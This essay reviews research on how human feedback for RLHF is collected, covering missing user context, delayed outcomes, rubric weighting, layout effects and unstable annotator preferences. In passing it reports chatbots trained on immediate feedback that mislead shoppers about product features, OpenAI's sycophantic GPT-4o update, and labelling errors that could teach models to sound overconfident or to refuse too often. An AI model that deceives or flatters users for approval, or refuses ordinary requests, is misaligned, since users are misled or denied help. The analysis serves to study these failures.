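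This is a good argument for judging answers as policies, but an ordinary comparison doesn't require annotators to do that. To do so, they would have to weigh the nurse's convenience against the parent's safety and estimate how many of each are asking. The InstructGPT rule for borderline cases required annotators only to consider which answer they would rather receive. Pooling many such judgements comes close to judging a policy only if the people annotators imagine resemble the people who ask. Even then, a count of votes doesn't measure how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

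An answer written without knowing who asked may also suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's context-free answers were to different kinds of user. Gemini gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. This finding is tentative because human ratings correlated only weakly with Gemini's on income (0.28) and moderately on age (0.65).

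It can help to give a judge information that the answering model didn't have. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and little support, the judge rated the same answers 5 without the profile and 3 with it. For the least vulnerable users, its ratings without the profile were about right or slightly too strict.

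The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the prompt. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from a judge without the profile. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. But the effect undermines the idea that the model and the judge should always have the same information. Even if the model isn't to blame for missing a danger it couldn't have known about, a judge who sees the danger can reward answers that include a warning or ask a question.

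Isolated comparisons may discourage clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators compare a complete answer with a question whose benefit comes only later in the conversation. They simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, and labelled the first response that led more users to the answer they wanted as better. Three small models trained on these labels scored 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100 for matching different users' expected answers. With a reward model built from single-turn comparisons, the same models scored 28.3 to 30.9. The test somewhat favoured the new labels, because they relied on known correct answers to the same kind of factual question, while the reward model was a general one. The users were simulated in both cases.

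The objection is also weaker when assistants remember their users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 judgements of answers that drew on stored information about the user. An annotator who can't see that information can't tell a helpful reference to it from a false or intrusive one.

### Judging before the outcome is known

Even an annotator who knew everything about the user would usually be judging the answer before its consequences were clear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs an 8K television but can't see which models are 8K, so they have to ask. If the chatbot falsely says that one is, the customer is happy with the conversation and only later discovers the mistake.

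The researchers trained small Llama models on feedback from a larger language model that played the customer. They scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When the simulated customer judged the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before judging, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

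Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots got almost identical ratings straight after the chat, so collecting more of those ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading people. The simulated outcomes have to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so that it gains nothing by overselling, but the method can work even if they aren't perfectly accurate.

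Shopping is an easy case, because a television either has the feature or lacks it. Career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and simulating that far ahead would be mostly guesswork. Liang and colleagues also used a language model instead of human annotators to produce the training feedback. Still, a paid annotator is in a worse position than the customer in their study, because she never receives the television.

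OpenAI had a related problem in 2025 with feedback from users rather than paid annotators. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

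OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But the users who gave a thumbs-up knew who they were and why they had asked, so missing context can't explain their approval. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If so, outside annotators have an advantage, since it is easier to see through flattery aimed at someone else.

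### What annotators think the system can do

An annotator's label may also depend on her beliefs about the system she is training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between a safe and a risky action. The safe action is worth 0. The risky one leads to a second choice, where the system can win or lose. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An annotator who expects the trained system to win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and prefers it. If the system actually wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and her label has taught the system to make the worse choice. An annotator who underestimates the system can make the opposite mistake.

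Their model keeps the form of the Bradley-Terry formula, but the scores depend on how the annotator expects the system to behave afterwards. They also prove a limit on the loss in a simplified setting with consistent labels. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before it. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.1 can cause a loss of up to 1.

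The researchers tested the theory in a small simulation where a system had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They made the system act at random some of the time and varied how often the simulated annotator believed this happened. A correct belief gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. When the system acted at random more often than the annotator believed, it often learned to walk too close to the edge.

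They also ran an experiment in which people compared fast and cautious driving by a simulated car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it crash, and a third group saw no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about.

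The participants in that experiment weren't judging a chatbot, but the same reasoning applies to the painkiller question. An exact dose is the better answer for a nurse only if the model reliably gets doses right. Annotators who know a project only by its code name have little basis for judging the model's reliability beyond the answers in front of them and their experience with other chatbots.

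## Splitting one judgement into separate criteria

When an annotator picks between two answers about a child's painkiller dose, she may be weighing whether the dose is right, whether the warnings are adequate and whether a worried parent could follow the advice. Her choice shows which answer she preferred, but not how she judged each of these criteria. A developer can instead ask about each criterion separately and combine the replies. This recovers the missing information, but the combined result can differ from the same annotators' overall judgement.

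### The case for narrow questions

People easily mistake well-written text for accurate text. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects someone's judgement of individual qualities. An annotator who finds an answer easy to read is more likely to rate it as true without checking. This mistake is easy to make with rating scales. The researchers sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals in which people graded ChatGPT's answers, and nine used such a scale for factual correctness or completeness.

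Elangovan and colleagues' remedy is to split a text into atomic facts, statements small enough to check one at a time. To measure how complete a summary is, a designer lists the facts it should contain, annotators mark each one as present or absent, and software adds up the marks. In their checklist, they also advise designers to break hard tasks into easier ones and to put each question in a separate task, so that one answer doesn't bias another. But they concede that splitting loses some information, because nobody can judge from a list of facts whether a text is coherent.

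Coyne recommends splitting for a different reason in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Helpfulness alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length, and the right annotators for one of these may be wrong for another. A single comparison uses the same pool of annotators, set of instructions and rule for combining labels for all of them. Coyne would give each criterion its own process, matched to the role its annotators play: extension, evidence or authority. He accepts that this takes more computing power, and that at some point adding another process would not be worthwhile.

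Splitting also shows trade-offs. If annotators prefer a tactful answer with a small error to a blunt one without it, a comparison records only that preference, while separate labels also record that the preferred answer was less accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to uncover such trade-offs. One group of annotators checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall rating from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

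Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. A developer that trains on overall ratings therefore gives truth a low weight, although nobody chose that weight. Annotators may care about truth but have missed many of the factual errors, and the model learns the same thing from their ratings either way.

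### When the criteria and the verdict disagree

Combining separate answers creates a problem of its own. Say that an answer is good only if it is both accurate and appropriate, and that three annotators judge it as follows:

| | Accurate? | Appropriate? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

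All three annotators are consistent, but the result depends on how the developer combines their judgements. If the developer takes a majority on each criterion, the answer passes both and counts as good. If the developer takes a majority of the overall verdicts, the answer is bad by two votes to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem is not limited to majority voting. For logically connected questions like these, no rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it must accept any consistent set of individual judgements, ignore who gave which judgement, and settle every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question. So a developer has to compromise, either by letting the criteria determine the verdict, which is what splitting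 does, or by keeping the majority's verdict and accepting that the majority's views on the criteria contradict it.

Whether it is better to take a majority vote on each criterion or on whole verdicts depends partly on whether the criteria have right answers. Suppose three annotators each judge each criterion correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Voting by criterion is then much better at recognising good answers, accepting an accurate and appropriate answer about 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on whole verdicts. But it is somewhat worse at catching bad ones, wrongly accepting an accurate but inappropriate answer 17% of the time, compared with 11%.

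That argument works for a drug dose, but it is much weaker when people disagree about what is appropriate and no independent fact settles the question. In the table, two of the three annotators would reject the answer, and a developer that wants to know what people find acceptable has a good reason to listen to them.

If 60 of 100 annotators call an answer accurate and 60 call it appropriate, the number who accept it on both counts could be anything from 20 to 60. The developer can count them if the same people judged both criteria. Giving each criterion to different people is the surest way to stop one judgement from influencing the other, but then nobody has made both judgements, and even an unlimited supply of such labels couldn't show how many people would accept the answer as a whole.

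### Describing a feature and finding a violation

The discursive dilemma assumes that each annotator gives the same answers however the developer arranges the questions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people describe a thing differently when they are also deciding whether it breaks a rule. The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features. A dog broke the rules, for example, if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

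Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 2,000 images or comments for each code. One group never saw the code and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone reported at least one feature. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

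The two procedures are logically equivalent, but the answers of people who only described the features implied more violations under all four codes. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. In tests of individual items, the two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

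Errors that add up across features could produce some of this gap. Someone who wrongly reports each of three features one time in ten, independently, would flag 27% of acceptable dogs, because one mistake is enough. But people who were deciding about violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who were only describing them, so these errors can't account for all of the gap.

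Missing context does not explain the difference either. The researchers told a third group why the features mattered, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, without showing them the rule. This group's answers still differed from the direct verdicts, and for meals and dogs the extra context did not significantly change people's descriptions. In further checks, neither the order in which people gave their verdict and looked for the features nor asking about violating the code rather than complying with it made a significant difference.

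Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. A wrong finding of guilt may do so, unlike a wrong description. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it directly.

The difference also affected trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Classifiers trained on the descriptions were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

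These classifiers are too harsh only if the direct verdicts are the right standard. Someone who wants strict enforcement could argue that people are too lenient once they know what is at stake, and the researchers leave open which procedure is correct. They also selected items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample.

The dog study did not involve chatbots, but safety checklists for chatbots can have the same structure. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators, for example, checked answers for 19 categories of harm. If an annotator wrongly saw each category in 1% of harmless answers, and these mistakes were independent, she would mark about 17% of harmless answers as unsafe. A model trained on her labels could learn to refuse too often, even though her error rate for each category was low. Unlike the people who only described dogs,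 those annotators knew that they were judging safety, so they may have marked answers as safe when they were unsure.

### How the layout changes the labels

After fixing the questions and definitions, a designer still has to decide how to arrange them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

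| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

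The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also required the fewest clicks, so Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice. Survey researchers have long known that people save effort by settling for the first acceptable option, which could explain why annotators ticked fewer boxes when they could label a tweet in one step. Asking about each label separately could also increase the number of labels by making annotators look harder for something to report.

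The order of the questions also mattered. Annotators who began with the offensive-language questions answered yes to them 59.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for those who first labelled their whole batch for hate speech. The researchers suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second batch.

To see whether these differences carry over to trained models, they trained versions of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the single-screen model's predictions agreed less with those of the other four models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). All five models were trained on the same tweets, so the screen design changed what the model treated as offensive.

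The experiment can't show which layout is best because the researchers had no independent standard for what counts as hateful or offensive. The direction of the effect may not be stable either. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), summarised by Kern and colleagues, the single screen produced the *highest* rate of offensive-language labels, at 40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% with two-screen layouts. Designers therefore can't safely correct for layout without running a test.

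### Separate questions with one impression behind them

Splitting can also fail because annotators answer several questions from one overall impression. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) measured this on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Annotators rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In some tasks they rated a single criterion, and in others they rated all five together.

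When annotators rated all five criteria together, their scores for the same text were closer to each other across criteria. The average variance across criteria fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles. The average score barely moved, so a developer who checked only averages would have missed the change. Ito and Kashima interpret the fall in variance as a halo effect.

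A halo effect is probably part of the explanation, but the study's design exaggerates it by an unknown amount. The researchers published the single-criterion tasks on different days. If an annotator was a little stricter on Tuesday than on Monday, her scores for the same text would differ for reasons unrelated to the criteria. Rating all the criteria at once removes that inconsistency, so the scores could be closer together even without a halo effect.

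Collecting the five ratings separately also cost twice as much, because the researchers paid 2 cents for a rating on one criterion and 5 cents for a task with all five. As a cheaper alternative, they built a statistical model that estimates each annotator's general impression of a text and separates it from her scores on the criteria. With panels of five to ten annotators, the model improved estimates of a text's general quality at every panel size for reviews and at all but one for profiles. Its estimates for individual criteria improved less consistently.

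Telling annotators to keep the criteria apart doesn't necessarily work. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, some annotators saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They rightly marked it down for irrelevance, but they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which a mismatched prompt can't cause. They did so despite instructions to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because annotators rated the mismatched answer below the other answer more than 97% of the time.

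A confident tone misled annotators even more. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer in different styles and hid these instructions from the annotators. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The table shows how often the annotators and the researchers found a factual error.

| Style requested | Errors found by annotators | Errors found by the researchers |
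|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The exact figures are uncertain, since the researchers checked only a subset and knew what they were testing. But the gap is large, and it appeared when annotators were asked specifically about facts and told to look them up. A separate accuracy rating doesn't help much if annotators base it on how confident the answer sounds.

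Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so training on them could make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate. As preliminary evidence, the researchers report that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that RLHF was the cause.

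The criteria also influence the verdict. Some annotators gave an overall score after working through the list of errors, and their scores followed almost every listed error more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. This might be an improvement if the list reminds annotators to check things they would otherwise overlook. But whoever writes the list also influences the overall scores, including any that a developer collects as an independent check on the criteria.

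AI judges have a similar weakness. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used human scores to separate texts that were about equally good on every criterion from uneven texts, which were much better or worse on the criterion being tested than on the rest. A judge that lets other criteria influence its score should do worse on the uneven texts. Across ten language models and three methods of judging, every combination they tried did significantly worse on the uneven texts for at least one criterion. When Llama 3.3 70B explained its reasoning before scoring news summaries, the correlation between its scores and human scores was on average 0.30 lower for the uneven ones.

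Obvious remedies did little. Telling three of the models to ignore the other criteria left the average gap almost unchanged. Scoring the criteria one at a time was clearly better than scoring them together for only one of the three models. Replacing each criterion with a set of yes-or-no questions narrowed the gap on news summaries but widened it on conversations. Making the models delete irrelevant evidence from their written reasoning before scoring worked better, though it reduced the average gap by only about 0.02.

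Checking atomic facts worked much better. FactScore breaks a summary into small statements and tests whether the source document supports each one. Its gap was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for ordinary AI judges on the same criterion. This supports the advice from Elangovan and colleagues, at least where a document exists to check against, but there is no comparable source for checking whether an answer was tactful.

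Li and Chaturvedi think that human annotators are less prone to this problem, because people agreed about as often on uneven texts as on even ones. That is weak evidence, since a confident tone could mislead everyone in the same way.

### Rubrics and the people who set the weights

Rubrics are now the most systematic form of splitting. A grader marks each item separately, and the developer combines the marks into one score. Researchers use these scores to train models as well as to test them, and Li and Chaturvedi cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) as one example. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum:

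score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the number of points the item is worth. Here is how a short rubric might score two answers to a parent's question about a painkiller:

| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | Yes | No |
| Says when to call a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | 1 | Yes | Yes |
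| Acknowledges the parent's worry | 1 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

Answer A wins. If the correct dose were worth 2 points instead of 4, A would score 3 and B would win with 4. No grader would have changed a mark, but training would push the model towards the answer with the wrong dose.

Adding up points also lets an answer make up for a failure on one item with points from the others. The designer of this rubric may consider the correct dose a requirement, but it is worth 4 points, so an answer that gets only the dose right ties with one that gets everything else right. To guarantee that an answer with the wrong dose always scores lower than one with the correct dose, the dose item has to be worth more than all the others combined. The designer could instead give any answer with a wrong dose a score of zero. That is closer to the rule in the discursive dilemma, where an answer had to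 be both accurate and appropriate.

Giving every item the same number of points doesn't avoid the choice, because the number of items then acts as the weight. In the example, a designer might replace the line about the parent's worry with three lines, each worth 1 point, for greeting the parent warmly, acknowledging the worry and ending with reassurance. If B meets all three, its total rises to 6 and it beats A, even though the dose is still worth 4. Qualities that are easy to describe in several ways can gain influence this way without anyone deciding that they matter more.

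Adding up the marks can also magnify a halo effect. A grader who likes B's reassuring tone might wrongly mark its dose as correct, which would raise B's score from 4 to 8. Independent errors on a long rubric tend to cancel out, but errors caused by one favourable impression all raise the score. Giving accuracy more points would increase the effect of this mistake.

Much of the value judgement therefore lies in the weights, which designers usually set. Doctors or lawyers may write the individual items, and careful annotators may grade responses against them, but neither group necessarily decides how much warmth should count relative to completeness. A developer who collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trains one reward model on both, also has to decide how much each should count.

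In defence of splitting, Coyne fairly points out that every method that ends in a single score, including an ordinary comparison, weighs the criteria somehow. A rubric at least has its weights written down, so a critic who can see them can change a weight from 4 to 2 and find out which answers would win. He leaves open who should choose the weights, though he thinks the same three roles apply to that question.

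Instead of choosing the weights, a developer could estimate them from annotators' overall ratings, much as Hosking and colleagues did with their regression. But the annotators in that study penalised refusals heavily and factual errors only lightly, and they overlooked most of the factual errors in confident answers. Weights estimated from their ratings would reproduce the priorities that made an overall score unreliable.

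## Whether a quick answer is a stable preference

Comparisons, ratings and rubrics all assume that an annotator has a preference to report. A developer can test this assumption by showing her the same two answers again once she has forgotten her first choice. If she switches, asking only once would have led the developer to mistake her choice for a settled view.

### No opinion, a passing opinion or a different question

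Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no view and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea of "non-attitudes" to annotators, who may have to score a routine greeting on the same scale as medical advice.

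People can also build a preference while they are answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people use whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. Someone may choose option A over option B and then give B the higher score when rating each one. A treatment's "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although they mean the same thing. Such a preference still tells us something about what a person cares about, but the person might have answered differently at another time or if the question had been worded differently.

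Annotators may also interpret the same question differently. If a developer asks which reply to a worried parent is more helpful, one annotator may look for the most information, another for kindness and another for practical steps. Their labels can conflict even if all three would agree on which reply is kindest. This differs from a stable disagreement about values, where people understand the question the same way and still want different things.

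Having annotators label the same pair twice can reveal some of these problems. An annotator with no opinion chooses roughly at random, so her two labels match about half the time. If she builds her preference on the spot, her labels match more often, and when they differ, the change tends to follow something such as the wording or order of the answers. But an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "kind" gives the same label every time, so comparing her labels with each other won't reveal how she understood the word. A developer would have to ask her or look for patterns across groups of annotators.

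### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used datasets rarely have anyone judge the same output twice. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

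Missing context can't easily explain these changes, because the participants were judging answers to their own questions. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences. But ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to "about the same" rather than from one answer to the other.

With only two labels per pair, even an exact agreement rate of 68% couldn't distinguish between two very different accounts. Leaving ties aside, people could have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest, since 36% plus half of 64% is 68%. Or they could lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is also 0.68. The Bradley-Terry model can represent an 80% lean accurately, as a score gap of about 1.4, but if people are guessing on 64% of the pairs, most of the labels reflect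 no preference.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

This is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it might seem. The page showed the swapped answer on its own, so people may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some of their explanations still fitted the original choice, and the experiment didn't include a second choice. The results do suggest that an annotator's confident explanation of a preference is poor evidence that she held it.

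Wu also found that ordinary tests of a reward model may not reveal unreliable labels. Swapping a random 10% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, but the model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer (correlation 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels).

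### How often scores changed in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two public datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found pairs of similar items rated by the same person, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

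For a stricter test, they narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs down to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers then judged what had probably gone wrong in each:

| Classification | Pairs | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
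| Preference built on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

One annotator's three scores for the greeting could account for three of the 44 pairs. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They put all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under "no real opinion", and one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They examined only pairs with large differences, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes (25 of 44) does not apply to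 all labels.

Random scores for greetings probably do little harm to a model's values. Ghafouri and colleagues are more concerned about ethical and political judgements, but only four of the 44 pairs involved such content. That is too few to establish how often people change their answers to ethical and political questions.

The larger counts are also hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different texts and may have had a good reason to change her score. An appendix reports far more inconsistent pairs at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 out of 43,933, and does not explain why this differs from the 136 out of 683.

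No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts that the embedding model scored as similar. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The second request is more intrusive, and annotators rated it 23 points more harmful on average. The researchers expected a difference in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations were differences of more than 15 points in the direction they expected.

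The three pairs the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. In 16.7% of observations of these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for these two wordings were 15 points apart, so annotators as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

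Both datasets also record scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. Someone who scores an answer 60 one day and 80 the next may prefer it to the alternative on both days. The three-day retest is much smaller, but it is closer to what annotators do for RLHF.

### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people's changes of mind don't cancel out over many labels, as random changes would tend to, because the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. The researchers report that dropping the less consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

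That filter removed the half of the annotators who were above the median for inconsistency, not just a few careless ones. The 18.6% comes from simulations with panels of five. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts but doesn't show how this becomes 18.6%. It also doesn't compare the filter with dropping a random half of the annotators, which would presumably have flipped some verdicts too.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it does not come from repeated questions. For each annotator, the researchers took her scores for all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compared their spread with the spread of random sets of her own scores:

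inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means her scores for privacy prompts vary about as much as her scores in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that she has no structured view of privacy.

But someone who rates everything near the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by her own baseline deals with the simplest version of this objection, since scores that all lie between 90 and 100 make both variances small. It doesn't help if her scores are near the top only for certain themes. Suppose two annotators both have a baseline variance of 900 and rate the same five prompts about privacy:

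| | Scores | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 97 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Annotator 2 | 40, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 74 | 464 | 0.52 |

Annotator 2 may be carefully distinguishing mild requests from serious ones, and might give the same scores next week. By this measure, though, she is less consistent and more lenient. The limits of the scale could therefore produce at least part of the 13-point difference. A filter based on the ratio would also risk the same mistake as OpenAI's agreement test, removing people for their standards rather than their carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

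They also argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and because they depend on wording and content. But they give no separate figures for these people. Someone can pass an attention check and still move the slider carelessly for "Hello", so inattention remains a plausible explanation for many of the PRISM cases.

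Another objection is that better statistical models could correct for the problem. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, proposes estimating how reliable each annotator is and relying more on labels that annotators agree on. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such methods but argue that different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. In their view, a developer should discard labels with no opinion behind them, but write a better question when labels change with the wording.

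This reply is good because a method that rewards consensus could mark down an annotator who reads "helpful" as "kind", even though her labels are stable and the fault is in the question. The other reply, that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend to be lenient, depends on the disputed ratio.

### Time, pay and strain

An annotator also needs enough time to form a preference. Under a flat rate per task, every extra minute of thought lowers her hourly pay. In an AFP report carried by CTV News in October 2025, Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five data-labelling platforms from Colombia, said she earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. To earn that much, an annotator would have to finish a task every 56 seconds at 25 cents each, or about every 11 seconds at 5 cents. Fuentes did not say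 that she compared chatbot answers, but anyone paid per task has the same reason to hurry.

Hourly pay removes that incentive, but annotators may still be under pressure to work quickly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions.

Insecure work can lead to very long sessions too. Katya's first project at Mercor paused two days after she started and was cancelled soon afterwards. When the firm offered her another, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep, according to 凤凰网. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes people with full-time jobs who do AI training work in their off-hours. These accounts make tiredness likely, but they don't measure its effect on labels. The closest evidence is that offensive-language labels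 dropped in the second batches of Kern and colleagues' experiment, though the drop may have had other causes.

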